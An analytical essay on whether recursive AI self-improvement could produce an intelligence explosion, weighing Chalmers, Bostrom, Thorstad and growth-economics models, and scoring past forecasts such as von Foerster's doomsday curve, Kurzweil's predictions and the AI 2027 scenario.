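The step to superintelligence is much harder to defend. Suppose the first AI to surpass its makers is δ times as intelligent as they are. Chalmers assumed that this AI can build another that is at least δ times as intelligent as itself, that its successor can do the same, and so on. After n generations, intelligence is at least δⁿ times the makers' level. If δ is 1.1, a gain of 10% each time, and superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, 49 generations are enough.

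This assumption rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis would fail if each gain were half the one before, say 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. The machines would then never get more than about 21% above their starting point. McDermott raised the same possibility. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule it out, because only a machine that beats its maker by at least δ counts as the next in the series. He was right about the logic, but a definition can't guarantee that such a machine can be built.

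Chalmers wrote only a few sentences on why the thesis might be true. He thought a 10% gain in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that produce a gain of more than 10%. His one example was that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

Thorstad makes two good objections to this example. First, it is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that high returns would continue through dozens of generations. Second, it conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design a computer. Thorstad adds that replacing "intelligence" with "design ability" throughout would not fix the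 example, since it is far from obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

Chalmers claimed only "some plausibility" for the thesis, and he called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. He needed the thesis to hold for just one type of system, and only for a limited number of generations. He added that if the gains in intelligence tailed off, much faster hardware might still produce some of the same effects. These concessions make the premise easier to believe, but they are not evidence for it.

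Chalmers also showed that the argument can work without treating intelligence as a single quantity. It needs some ability G that amplifies itself, so that a system with more G can build systems with proportionately more G, and large enough gains in G must bring gains in some other ability H that people care about. G might be skill at programming and H some kind of reasoning. This answers critics who deny that intelligence is one quantity, but it adds the premise that H improves with G, without which an explosion in programming skill would be of limited interest. Chalmers thought this premise more plausible when H is the ability to do science than when it is the ability to be happy.

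### Hanson, Prinz and the other commentators

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to the paper. Chalmers counted about four that endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, eleven or so that were sympathetic, three that were mildly sceptical and seven that were thoroughly sceptical. He had hoped that sceptics would say which premise they rejected. Three of the seven thorough sceptics engaged with the argument in detail, and the other four hardly did. He was also mildly disappointed that nobody concentrated on the proportionality thesis, which he had called perhaps the most promising place to resist the argument.

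Reasoning alone was enough to answer some of the objections. Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that ordinary computers can never create a machine of a more powerful computational class, and concluded that ordinary AI could never lead to superintelligence. Chalmers replied that superintelligence does not require a more powerful class. If human minds are equivalent to ordinary computers, then a mouse and Einstein belong to the same class, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that Einstein was near the limit of intelligence within it.

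Robin Hanson complained that Chalmers had claimed too little. Hanson argued that humanity's mental capacities have already grown enormously and will meet Chalmers's definition of superintelligence within a few centuries if historical trends continue. IQ scores, for example, have risen by about three points a decade, a pattern known as the Flynn effect. Experts learn little from a prediction that any normal continuation of history would fulfil.

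Chalmers answered that these trends are too slow. Three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which would make people cleverer than anyone alive today but not as far above us as we are above mice. Cultural and economic growth might do more, but he said that Hanson gave no argument for the enormous speed-up this would require. That was not quite fair, because Hanson had argued from past growth. He pointed out that the human population doubled roughly every hundred thousand years under foraging and every thousand years under farming, and that the world economy has doubled about every fifteen years in the industrial age. Another jump of similar size would bring a doubling every two or three months, although two earlier jumps are not many to extrapolate from.

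Hanson and Chalmers were also discussing different things, since Hanson was counting what a whole civilisation can do with its tools and institutions, while Chalmers was mostly thinking of individual systems. But Chalmers's reply doesn't answer all of Hanson's complaint. Chalmers made his premises safer by allowing centuries for them to come true, so we can infer little from his conclusion about what will happen in anyone's lifetime. A version that allowed only years would be far more informative, but it would also need far more support.

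Prinz, in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, objected that the argument proves "both too much and too little". He argued that if the reasoning works, a singularity has probably happened already. He based this on Bostrom's simulation argument. Superintelligent beings would run so many simulated worlds that most minds like ours would be inside them, so we are probably inside one too. Our creators would then be likely to destroy us before we became intelligent enough to threaten them.

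Chalmers replied that superintelligent beings would probably run millions of simulations at once without watching them, as scientists leave programs running overnight, and collect the statistics at the end. They could seal off the simulations well enough to have little to fear from us. Prinz also suggested that we might destroy ourselves through disease, weapons or environmental damage. Chalmers answered "perhaps so", because his conclusion applies only in the absence of defeaters.

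Prinz's prediction of doom depends on many guesses about the habits of hypothetical creators, and it does not show that any premise about AI is false. But the exchange does show how limited Chalmers's conclusion is, since his argument could be sound even if humanity were certain to die out next year. To estimate how likely superintelligence is, one must also estimate how likely the defeaters are, and the argument does not help with that.

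### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divided the problem into two quantities. Optimisation power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving a system, adjusted for its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Thorstad gives the formula that connects them:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

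Intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort applied divided by recalcitrance, the effort needed for each additional unit of intelligence. If one unit takes ten researcher-years and fifty researchers are at work, intelligence rises by five units a year. This formula is true by definition, so it gives no reason by itself to expect an explosion. It is useful because anyone applying it has to state how effort and recalcitrance will change. If an AI does all the design work and its effort is proportional to its intelligence, the shape of growth depends entirely on recalcitrance.

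| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Rate of improvement | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to 1/I | Proportional to I² | Singular |
| Stays constant | Proportional to I | Exponential |
| Rises in proportion to I | Constant | Linear |
| Rises in proportion to I² | Proportional to 1/I | Slows down steadily |

Bostrom's model uses the rule in the top row, which he took from the history of computing. He supposed that a roughly constant human effort had doubled the capacity of systems every 18 months. If the same effort takes a system from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 4, each added unit takes less effort, and recalcitrance falls as 1/I. He then supposed that an AI comes to contribute as much effort as the humans do, and that its contribution keeps growing with its intelligence. If c is the constant human effort, the rate of improvement becomes proportional to (c + I) × I. The next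 doubling then takes 7.5 months instead of 18. Intelligence has grown a thousandfold by just before month 18, when it becomes infinite.

Thorstad says that both parts of Bostrom's historical claim are wrong. Human effort was not constant, since economists estimate that doubling chip capacity took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Doubling chip capacity is also not the same as doubling intelligence.

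The correction about effort weakens the model less than Thorstad thinks. He concludes that the recalcitrance of hardware was increasing, but his eighteen-fold figure measures the effort needed for each doubling of chip capacity. Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort needed for each unit of improvement. Chip capacity doubled about every two years, so it grew about three-million-fold over that period, and the effort per unit fell by a factor of more than 100,000. That is a little slower than Bostrom's rule requires, but if research effort had grown in proportion to chip capacity, progress would still have accelerated sharply. Thorstad's case against the model therefore depends on his other point, that intelligence rises much more slowly than hardware.

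Bostrom also gave five reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Thorstad finds three of them plausible: engineers could quickly improve the first brain emulations, train AI on larger collections of text, and run it on better hardware. But he denies that any of these improvements would last long enough to produce superintelligence. The other two reasons were that a single clever insight might be the last thing needed for superintelligence, and that an AI might start to improve rapidly once its general reasoning became good enough. Thorstad says that these mostly restate the hope that an explosion will happen. This seems right, because they describe ways for recalcitrance to be low without giving evidence that it will be.

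### Thorstad's five doubts

Thorstad also gives his own reasons for thinking an explosion unlikely. He argues against a demanding version of the hypothesis, in which the general intelligence of self-improving AI grows at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, causing a break in human history that leaves our fate in the hands of machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than we are. Exponential growth is often too slow for this. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes twenty. Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea, and his five reasons for doubt all concern its growth.

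One of Thorstad's reasons for doubt is the initial implausibility that led him to put the burden of proof on advocates. Another is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back, where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad doubts that AI researchers would escape this pattern, because the problems themselves get harder, no matter who works on them.

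He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can't speed up one-tenth of an algorithm's work, the whole algorithm will run at most ten times faster, however much they speed up the rest. Better hardware depends on mines, factories and power stations, and one slow process can delay all the others. Physical limits raise a related doubt. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them.

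These are good reasons to expect growth to slow eventually, but we can't tell from them whether it would slow at twice human ability or at a million times. After Harris (2024) condensed Thorstad's paper for an online forum in *Summary*, one reader there asked why bottlenecks had not kept machines from surpassing people at chess and Go. Another thought researchers could often work around a shortage, for example by designing algorithms that learn from less data. Board games are an easy case, though, because a program can play against itself millions of times without waiting for anything to be manufactured.

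The last of the five doubts is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought roughly linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The game ratings are weaker evidence than they look because the Elo scale is logarithmic. Thorstad invited advocates to name a measure that had grown exponentially. METR's time horizon is now such a measure, though someone would still have to show how it relates to the ability to design better AI.

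### Is Thorstad's target too strong?

Several people who replied to Thorstad thought he had argued against the wrong position. In the discussion under Harris's summary, the researcher Jaime Sevilla said that Thorstad had conflated a very fast take-off with a slower one that is still hyperbolic. Sevilla argued that standard economic models predict hyperbolic growth even when ideas get harder to find, provided that AI can replace most human labour and people can turn economic output into more AI workers.

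Suppose each doubling in the efficiency of AI takes 50% more research than the one before, but also doubles the amount of research that AI systems can do. Then each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and if the first takes a year, infinitely many would fit into four years. If each doubling instead took three times as much research as the one before, each would take longer than the last. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so we can't tell from that alone which to expect.

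Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns decisive, since anyone can offset them with a stronger assumption about growth, but he wanted a strong argument for that assumption. He also said that his paper was about a technological singularity, not an economic one. Matthew Barnett did not see the distinction, because economists generally regard technological innovation as the main cause of long-term growth. But Harris pointed out that AI could do most of the work people do today without being clever enough to overpower them. Owen Cotton-Barratt offered an intermediate definition, in which the economy grows more than tenfold within a decade, or about 26% a year.

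A reader of *Summary*, Nicholas Kruus's separate digest of the paper, thought that the best arguments don't depend on claims about intelligence. If AI research makes AI labour cheap quickly enough, machines could do orders of magnitude more intellectual work than humans do, even if no single machine were orders of magnitude cleverer than a person. Because this claim is about the quantity of research, Thorstad's doubts about measuring intelligence have little force against it, but his doubts about bottlenecks still apply.

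The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of Forethought wrote the main scholarly reply, *Rebooting the singularity*, in 2025. They distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version has better arguments behind it and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version, using empirical evidence about machine learning and a mathematical model of the conditions for strong growth. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk, concedes more to the critics. It describes the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but says it is credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety.

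So the claim Thorstad argues against is stronger than what many proponents now assert, at least about how far the process would go. It was already stronger than Chalmers's claim about speed. Chalmers allowed decades for the step to superintelligence, and a hundredfold increase in thirty years requires only a doubling every four and a half years. But the claim's account of how growth would accelerate is still current. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines a software intelligence explosion as a sustained rise in the growth rate of AI technology, the kind of acceleration that Thorstad doubts.

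The weaker hypothesis also gives less support to arguments about danger. Thorstad points out that slower growth would give humans more time to react and rival projects more time to catch up, which would make it harder for a single system to take control. Anyone who gives up the extreme scenario therefore needs a new argument for why the outcome would be catastrophic.

Thorstad went too far when he wrote that the falsity of even the strong hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), AI researchers in a recent survey gave a median probability of 20% to explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence. A claim is controversial when half the respondents give it at least a 20% chance, even though their opinion is not an argument and 20% is well short of a prediction that it will happen.

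### What only measurement can decide

Philosophical arguments can show that human-level AI is possible unless something very strange is true of the brain, and that AI could probably go at least somewhat further. They cannot establish when either will happen, or that the gains would continue over many generations. Philosophers can, however, work out exactly what someone would have to measure to test that last premise.

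*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* does this by building both diminishing returns and bottlenecks into a model. Let r be the returns ratio λ/β, the returns to research effort divided by the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Let ε be the percentage by which research capacity rises when AI technology improves by 1%. The model produces an explosion if and only if

r × ε > 1

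In the long run, ε equals the smaller of two numbers: how fast effective computing power grows as the technology improves, and how fast the shrinking share of tasks that only humans can do stops holding research back. Chalmers's proportionality thesis and Thorstad's bottlenecks can therefore both be stated as claims about the size of a number. If r is 1.5 and ε is 1, their product is 1.5 and growth accelerates. If the tasks that only humans can do keep ε down to 0.5, the product is 0.75 and there is no explosion, although AI keeps improving.

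Nobody yet knows these numbers well. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes getting good estimates of research returns at the frontier of AI as a particular challenge. The link between computing power and research capacity is also disputed. In the discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a reader objected to its assumption that doubling effective computing power is equivalent to doubling the number of AI researchers, because identical copies of a system don't bring different ideas and training as new hires do.

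Kirk-Giannini answered with a thought experiment about a talented researcher named Ava. A company that could copy her would keep gaining excellent researchers, whereas a company that kept hiring would have to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The reader agreed that a few copies would help in proportion to their number, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots and become a "groupthink factory". Both accounts are plausible, and thinking harder about Ava won't show which effect is larger. Researchers could find out by giving the same research problem to different numbers of copies of AI systems and measuring their progress.

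The defeaters raise a different difficulty, because they depend partly on what people decide to do. Chalmers thought that a lack of motivation, or deliberate prevention, was more likely to stop an explosion than any limit on intelligence. He asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether the government might try to block AI beyond the human level because of the risks. They agreed that it would not, since a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

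## How well have dated predictions been made and checked?

Forecasters have been putting dates on explosive growth for more than sixty years, so we can now check some of their predictions. Many forecasters made this harder by giving no probabilities or not saying what would count as failure. People checking the predictions have also made mistakes, and the best-known finding about AI forecasts came from a misread spreadsheet.

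### The population curve that ended in 2026

The most precisely dated prediction was about human population rather than machines. In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Thorstad uses their model as a warning against extrapolation.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. The authors proposed the opposite for humans, who can communicate and form coalitions against the hazards of nature. If a larger population cooperates more effectively, its growth rate rises with its size:

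growth rate = a₀ × N^(1/k)

Here N is the population, and a₀ and k are constants. The solution is a hyperbola, which the authors fitted to 24 estimates of world population, starting at the time of Christ. For the year t, they obtained

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Because the exponent is close to 1, the population roughly doubles each time the time left until the end date halves. The formula typically differed from the historical estimates by about 7%, and the end date was uncertain by five and a half years either way. The exact day was von Foerster's birthday, chosen as a joke, as the biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026) for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

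| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | Just over 6 |
| November 2025 | 179 | About 8 |
| November 2026 | Infinite | 8.3 |

The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), found that the curve beat the conventional population projections of the 1960s and 1970s, which were repeatedly too low. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to decline only around 1993.

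Checking the growth rate would have exposed the problem much sooner. The formula requires growth of 1.5% a year in 1960 and 2.9% in 1993. Real growth in the 1960s was faster than the formula required, which kept the total ahead of the curve for a while. But Cohen points out in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that growth peaked early in that decade. The acceleration had therefore stopped about thirty years before the total fell behind the curve. Anyone testing a claim that AI progress is accelerating has the same reason to check the growth rate as well as the level.

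The margin of error does not explain the forecast's failure either. If we move the end date five and a half years later and keep the other constants the same, the formula still gives about 33 billion people for November 2026.

But the paper's forecast was conditional. Its subtitle says that the population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown" over the previous two thousand years, and its last section proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady by roughly halving the birth rate. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. People had fewer children without any such mechanism, so the condition was not met. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, therefore objects to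 treating the paper as a failed prophecy.

He is right about the last section, but the authors did much to encourage the prophetic reading. They put the date in the title and wrote that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years." When mathematicians and demographers attacked the paper in letters to *Science*, they defended it with apparent seriousness. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, is unsure whether von Foerster meant the paper as a warning, a satire or a mathematical trick.

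If a conditional forecast's condition fails, the forecast is untested rather than wrong. But von Foerster's paper also made a causal claim, that larger populations grow faster. That claim has failed since the 1960s, because growth slowed while the population was larger than ever. Birchenall argues that von Foerster mistook the demographic conditions of the time for permanent ones. The same distinction between forecast and causal claim applies to models of an intelligence explosion. If governments halted AI research, a forecast that assumed no halt would be untested, but its account of how AI speeds up research could still be right or wrong.

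### Ninety-five AI forecasts and a misread column

Most forecasts of human-level AI cannot be checked yet because their dates have not passed. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) instead looked for suspicious patterns in 95 such forecasts, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from publications since 1950. Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year, using the midpoint where the forecaster gave a range.

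The 95 forecasts disagreed widely, often by fifty years. They also clustered, with 34 putting human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the date of writing. That is soon enough to make a forecaster's work seem important but late enough that nobody can prove the forecast wrong for most of a career.

Zorpette complained that enthusiasts expect great advances just in time to save their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala also tested for this pattern, using 55 forecasts for which they could estimate when the forecaster would probably die. Only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the estimated death date. Zorpette may have been right about particular people, but the pattern is not general.

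Others remembered Armstrong and Sotala (2012) for finding that experts did no better than anyone else. More exactly, the two groups gave similar dates, which suggested that AI researchers had no special insight into the question. Four years later, Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It did have a column for how each person had reached the forecast, and 62 forecasts were marked "expert authority" there, the same as the number of experts in the paper.

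So the comparison was really between forecasts that rested on expert intuition and forecasts that rested on something else, such as a model or an argument. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared on both sides of it. Both authors accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the data by type of forecaster:

| Group | Forecasts 10–25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
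| Researchers aiming at human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, but that does not show who is right. People who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so the first group's optimism may have led to their expertise rather than resulted from it.

The mistaken column does not affect the wide disagreement, the test about lifespans, or the clustering across the whole set, although the clustering is much weaker among ordinary AI researchers. Nor does it affect the paper's general reason for doubt, which is that psychologists have found that experts judge best when they get quick feedback on repeated tasks, and someone who predicts the first human-level AI gets no such feedback.

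Armstrong and Sotala also reported that current forecasts looked just like 15 that had already failed. This resemblance is weaker evidence against current forecasts than it seems, because a forecast made after 1950 could have failed by 2012 only if its horizon was shorter than 62 years. The failed forecasts were therefore bound to have fairly short horizons.

### Vinge, Kurzweil and a prominent sceptic

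In 1993, Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, but on most readings it had not arrived by 2023. He also gave a wider range of 2005 to 2030. He was right that it would not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away. By then people may disagree about whether it has happened, because AI systems already outdo humans at some kinds of intellectual work but not others, and Vinge did not say how many kinds would be enough.

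Vinge also set himself a test, which was that progress in computer hardware would stall if no singularity was coming. Hardware kept improving through the early 2000s, so he passed, but this supports him only weakly because chipmakers put far more human researchers on the problem.

Kurzweil made many more forecasts that people can score. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described the world of 2009 in detail. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, divided this description into 172 statements. They asked nine volunteers to judge the statements in random order, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. Of the volunteers' 531 judgments, 42% rated a statement true or weakly true, 46% rated it false or weakly false, and the rest left it unclassified because the volunteers could not decide. A separate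 group of online volunteers gave harsher ratings in a less rigorous exercise.

Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned gave him 102 out of 108 and, later, 127 out of 147. Armstrong and colleagues thought 42% was impressive for such specific statements, but took the gap between the two sets of scores to mean that he learned little from his errors. They recommended paying more attention to his model of exponential trends in computing than to his judgment.

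The 42% figure is hard to judge because the study had no other forecaster's answers to compare it with. The statements were mostly about computers and how people would use them, so they are relevant to Kurzweil's claim about accelerating change but provide little evidence about whether machines will design better machines.

His larger forecasts have less of a track record. He told Doctorow that reverse-engineering the brain would take about twenty years. That time has passed, and AI has advanced through machine learning instead. He also predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires convincing people in conversation that it is human, by 2029, and that deadline has not yet arrived.

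Sceptics have usually given fewer dates, so their predictions are harder to check in this way. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who compared AI research to alchemy in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, did make predictions specific enough to score. Armstrong and colleagues credit him with several good ones: that the optimism of the time would fade, that good chess programs were a long way off, and that ambiguity in language would be a serious obstacle.

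But he also wrote that the boundary of what computers could do "may be near". He concluded that nobody could then work directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run researchers would have to think about non-digital machines. Digital computers can now beat every human at chess, translate between languages and write software. He described the difficulties of the 1960s correctly but wrongly treated them as permanent, much the same mistake that Birchenall finds in von Foerster.

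AI's founders had made the opposite error. In 1955, the organisers of a summer conference at Dartmouth College proposed that ten researchers could, in two months, make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues say that a neutral reader would have had good reason to trust these experts over Dreyfus, an outsider, but would have been wrong. Someone who then trusted Dreyfus about the next fifty years would also have been wrong.

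### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent forecast, is a story about how a fictional company called OpenBrain might automate its own research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. According to a video summary by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit, the scenario has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and a system better than any human at AI research a few months later. In one of the two endings, humans go extinct. Axios' *First look* reports that Vice President JD Vance read the scenario.

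The authors said they aimed for accuracy and tried to be concrete because claims about the future are often too vague. One of them, Eli Lifland, acknowledged the drawback of this approach in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. Each added detail makes a scenario easier to check but less likely to be true. A scenario with ten developments, each 90% likely given the ones before it, has only about a 35% chance of happening in full.

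The title misled some readers about what the authors believed. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, but that their medians were somewhat later. These views are consistent, since a forecaster can think 2027 is the most likely year and still think the event will probably happen later. But putting the medians next to the title from the start would have avoided some of the confusion.

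Some of the earliest disagreement came from within the project. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timeline forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. The makers of the published model later described its weaknesses. It extrapolated METR's time horizons until they were long enough for a superhuman coder, but nobody knew how long was enough. People also disagreed strongly about whether the trend would bend upwards, which could change the predicted date a great deal. One of the graphs the team shared also contained an error.

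In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with what had happened. They estimated that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted. Some of the individual results were:

- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, was 74.5% in mid-2025. They had predicted 85%, from a starting point of 72%.
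- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion by October, whereas the scenario had a company worth that much in June.
- The leading American companies were within about two months of one another. In the scenario, OpenBrain's rivals were three to nine months behind.

The overall figure depends on how one combines the results. The 65% comes from averaging categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and the median was 84%. The graders preferred categories because almost half of the individual predictions were about computing power. That is a fair reason, but a critic could have used a different average to make the scenario look better or worse.

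The graders also came to think that AI had been speeding up research less in early 2025 than the scenario assumed. On the blog Second Thoughts, one of them explained that this revised starting point was the main reason for a very low score for AI's contribution to research, and that the scenario was more wrong about the starting level than about the rate of change.

The forecasters' dates moved later during 2025, and by February 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The forecasters thought the scenario had been very accurate about the automation of coding in early 2026. They considered it less accurate about the middle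 of the year, because China had not centralized its AI projects under the state and they did not think the leading American laboratories were as secure as the scenario had supposed.

The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, just after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the estimate to mean that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, which put this one quantity five months ahead of the scenario. They now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, as long as nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

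Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of this 1.7-times speed-up by November below 4%. They published that number and a list of possible explanations, which is more than most forecasters do. The miss is a good reason to doubt the model's other narrow ranges, including those that point to early dates, though one miss doesn't prove that a model is bad, particularly as METR's estimate was itself quite uncertain.

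Zvi read the same evidence more cautiously in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He put the chance of such a researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting after ignoring earlier evidence. At the end of 2026, the scenario's early predictions look somewhat too fast on most measures, but the one most relevant to an intelligence explosion looks slightly too slow. The scenario's main claims are about 2027, so they can't be checked yet.

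### How to make a forecast that others can score

A forecast needs resolution criteria, which are the observations that would settle whether it came true. Vinge's forecast had none, and those in AI 2027 are weaker than they look. AI 2027 counts an AI as a superhuman researcher roughly when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI. The definition is clear, but no company is likely to test it. A forecaster could add a criterion that outsiders can observe, such as a laboratory training a better model after six months in which no human contributed to the research.

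Stated probabilities let readers tell bad luck from overconfidence. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publicly grades its own predictions. Of 69 made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Whether a 48% rate of full hits is good depends on how sure the forecasters were. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged across predictions, so lower is better. If partial hits count as misses, someone who had given every one of these predictions a 90% chance would score about 0.43, compared with 0.25 for someone who had said 50% each time.

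Forecasters also have to state their assumptions before they know the outcome. Until August 2026, AI 2027 had no settled position on whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its supporting documents implied that they did, but some of its authors had been assuming the opposite. The team then made all its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as technically feasible. This is clearer, but it creates the same difficulty as von Foerster's "if". The forecasters could say that their condition had failed if development slowed for political reasons, so they should also publish an unconditional probability.

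When forecasters change their minds, the old forecast should remain available with its date. People tend to remember having been right, so Armstrong and colleagues advise scoring only what someone wrote at the time. Kokotajlo has moved his dates later and then earlier again, which is hardly a fault, since forecasts ought to change with new evidence. Readers can check from the record of those changes whether he overreacts to the latest news.

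It also helps if someone other than the forecaster scores the predictions. Kurzweil's reviews of his own predictions show why, and even careful authors have to choose which average to report. *AI 2027 Tracker*, a website with no connection to the scenario's authors, lists the evidence for and against each of the scenario's predictions and what would change its verdict. But it uses the authors' own grades as one reference point, so it isn't fully independent.

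Surveys can reduce this problem by asking many people the same questions in advance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that the AI Digest ran for 2025. Participants expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%. They also predicted about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. They were too optimistic about the benchmark and too pessimistic about revenue, which would have been hard to discover by asking only whether AI progress would be fast.

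## What evidence is there that AI progress is feeding on itself?

Benchmark scores and revenue show how fast AI is improving, but not whether AI is causing the improvement. There was hardly any direct evidence on that question before 2025, because AI systems did very little AI research. There is now a fair amount, although much of it comes from the companies that sell the systems. It shows that AI is doing a rapidly growing share of AI research and is probably speeding it up. Whether this feedback is strong enough to cause an intelligence explosion depends on quantities that researchers have estimated only roughly.

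### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky tried to turn Good's argument into an empirical question about the returns on cognitive reinvestment. A mind that works on building better minds gains some intelligence, which it can use to build still better ones, and growth accelerates if each round leads to a larger gain in the next. He wanted each side to specify its curve of returns and say which rival curves it thought history had ruled out.

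Yudkowsky had only indirect historical evidence, because nobody could yet watch an AI do AI research. He discussed the evolution of human brains, the steady improvement of computer chips and the progress of chess programs, but people could argue at length about what any of these implied for machines that design machines. He called the subject an open problem and spent a chapter on the difference between what we want to know and what we can probably find out.

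Twelve years later, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data from AI itself, comparing how fast AI software was improving with how fast the research effort behind it was growing. Once AI does the research, better software amounts to more research effort, so the comparison indicates whether each improvement adds enough effort to produce the next one. The paper concluded that software was probably improving faster than effort was growing, which in its model makes progress accelerate.

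### The model behind the 2026 warning

In September 2026, Alan Chan and 21 colleagues, including senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Their own summary is GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. The supplementary material to their paper contains a model from the economics of growth, which Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, set out and extended:

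dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, E is the research effort that goes into improving it, and a constant would only change the units. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

More effort raises the pace through λ, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas lowers it through β. With human researchers, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, because better software means more or better researchers on the same computers. Replacing E with A (and again leaving out a constant) gives

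growth rate of A = A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A if r = λ/β is above 1. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls, although AI keeps improving.

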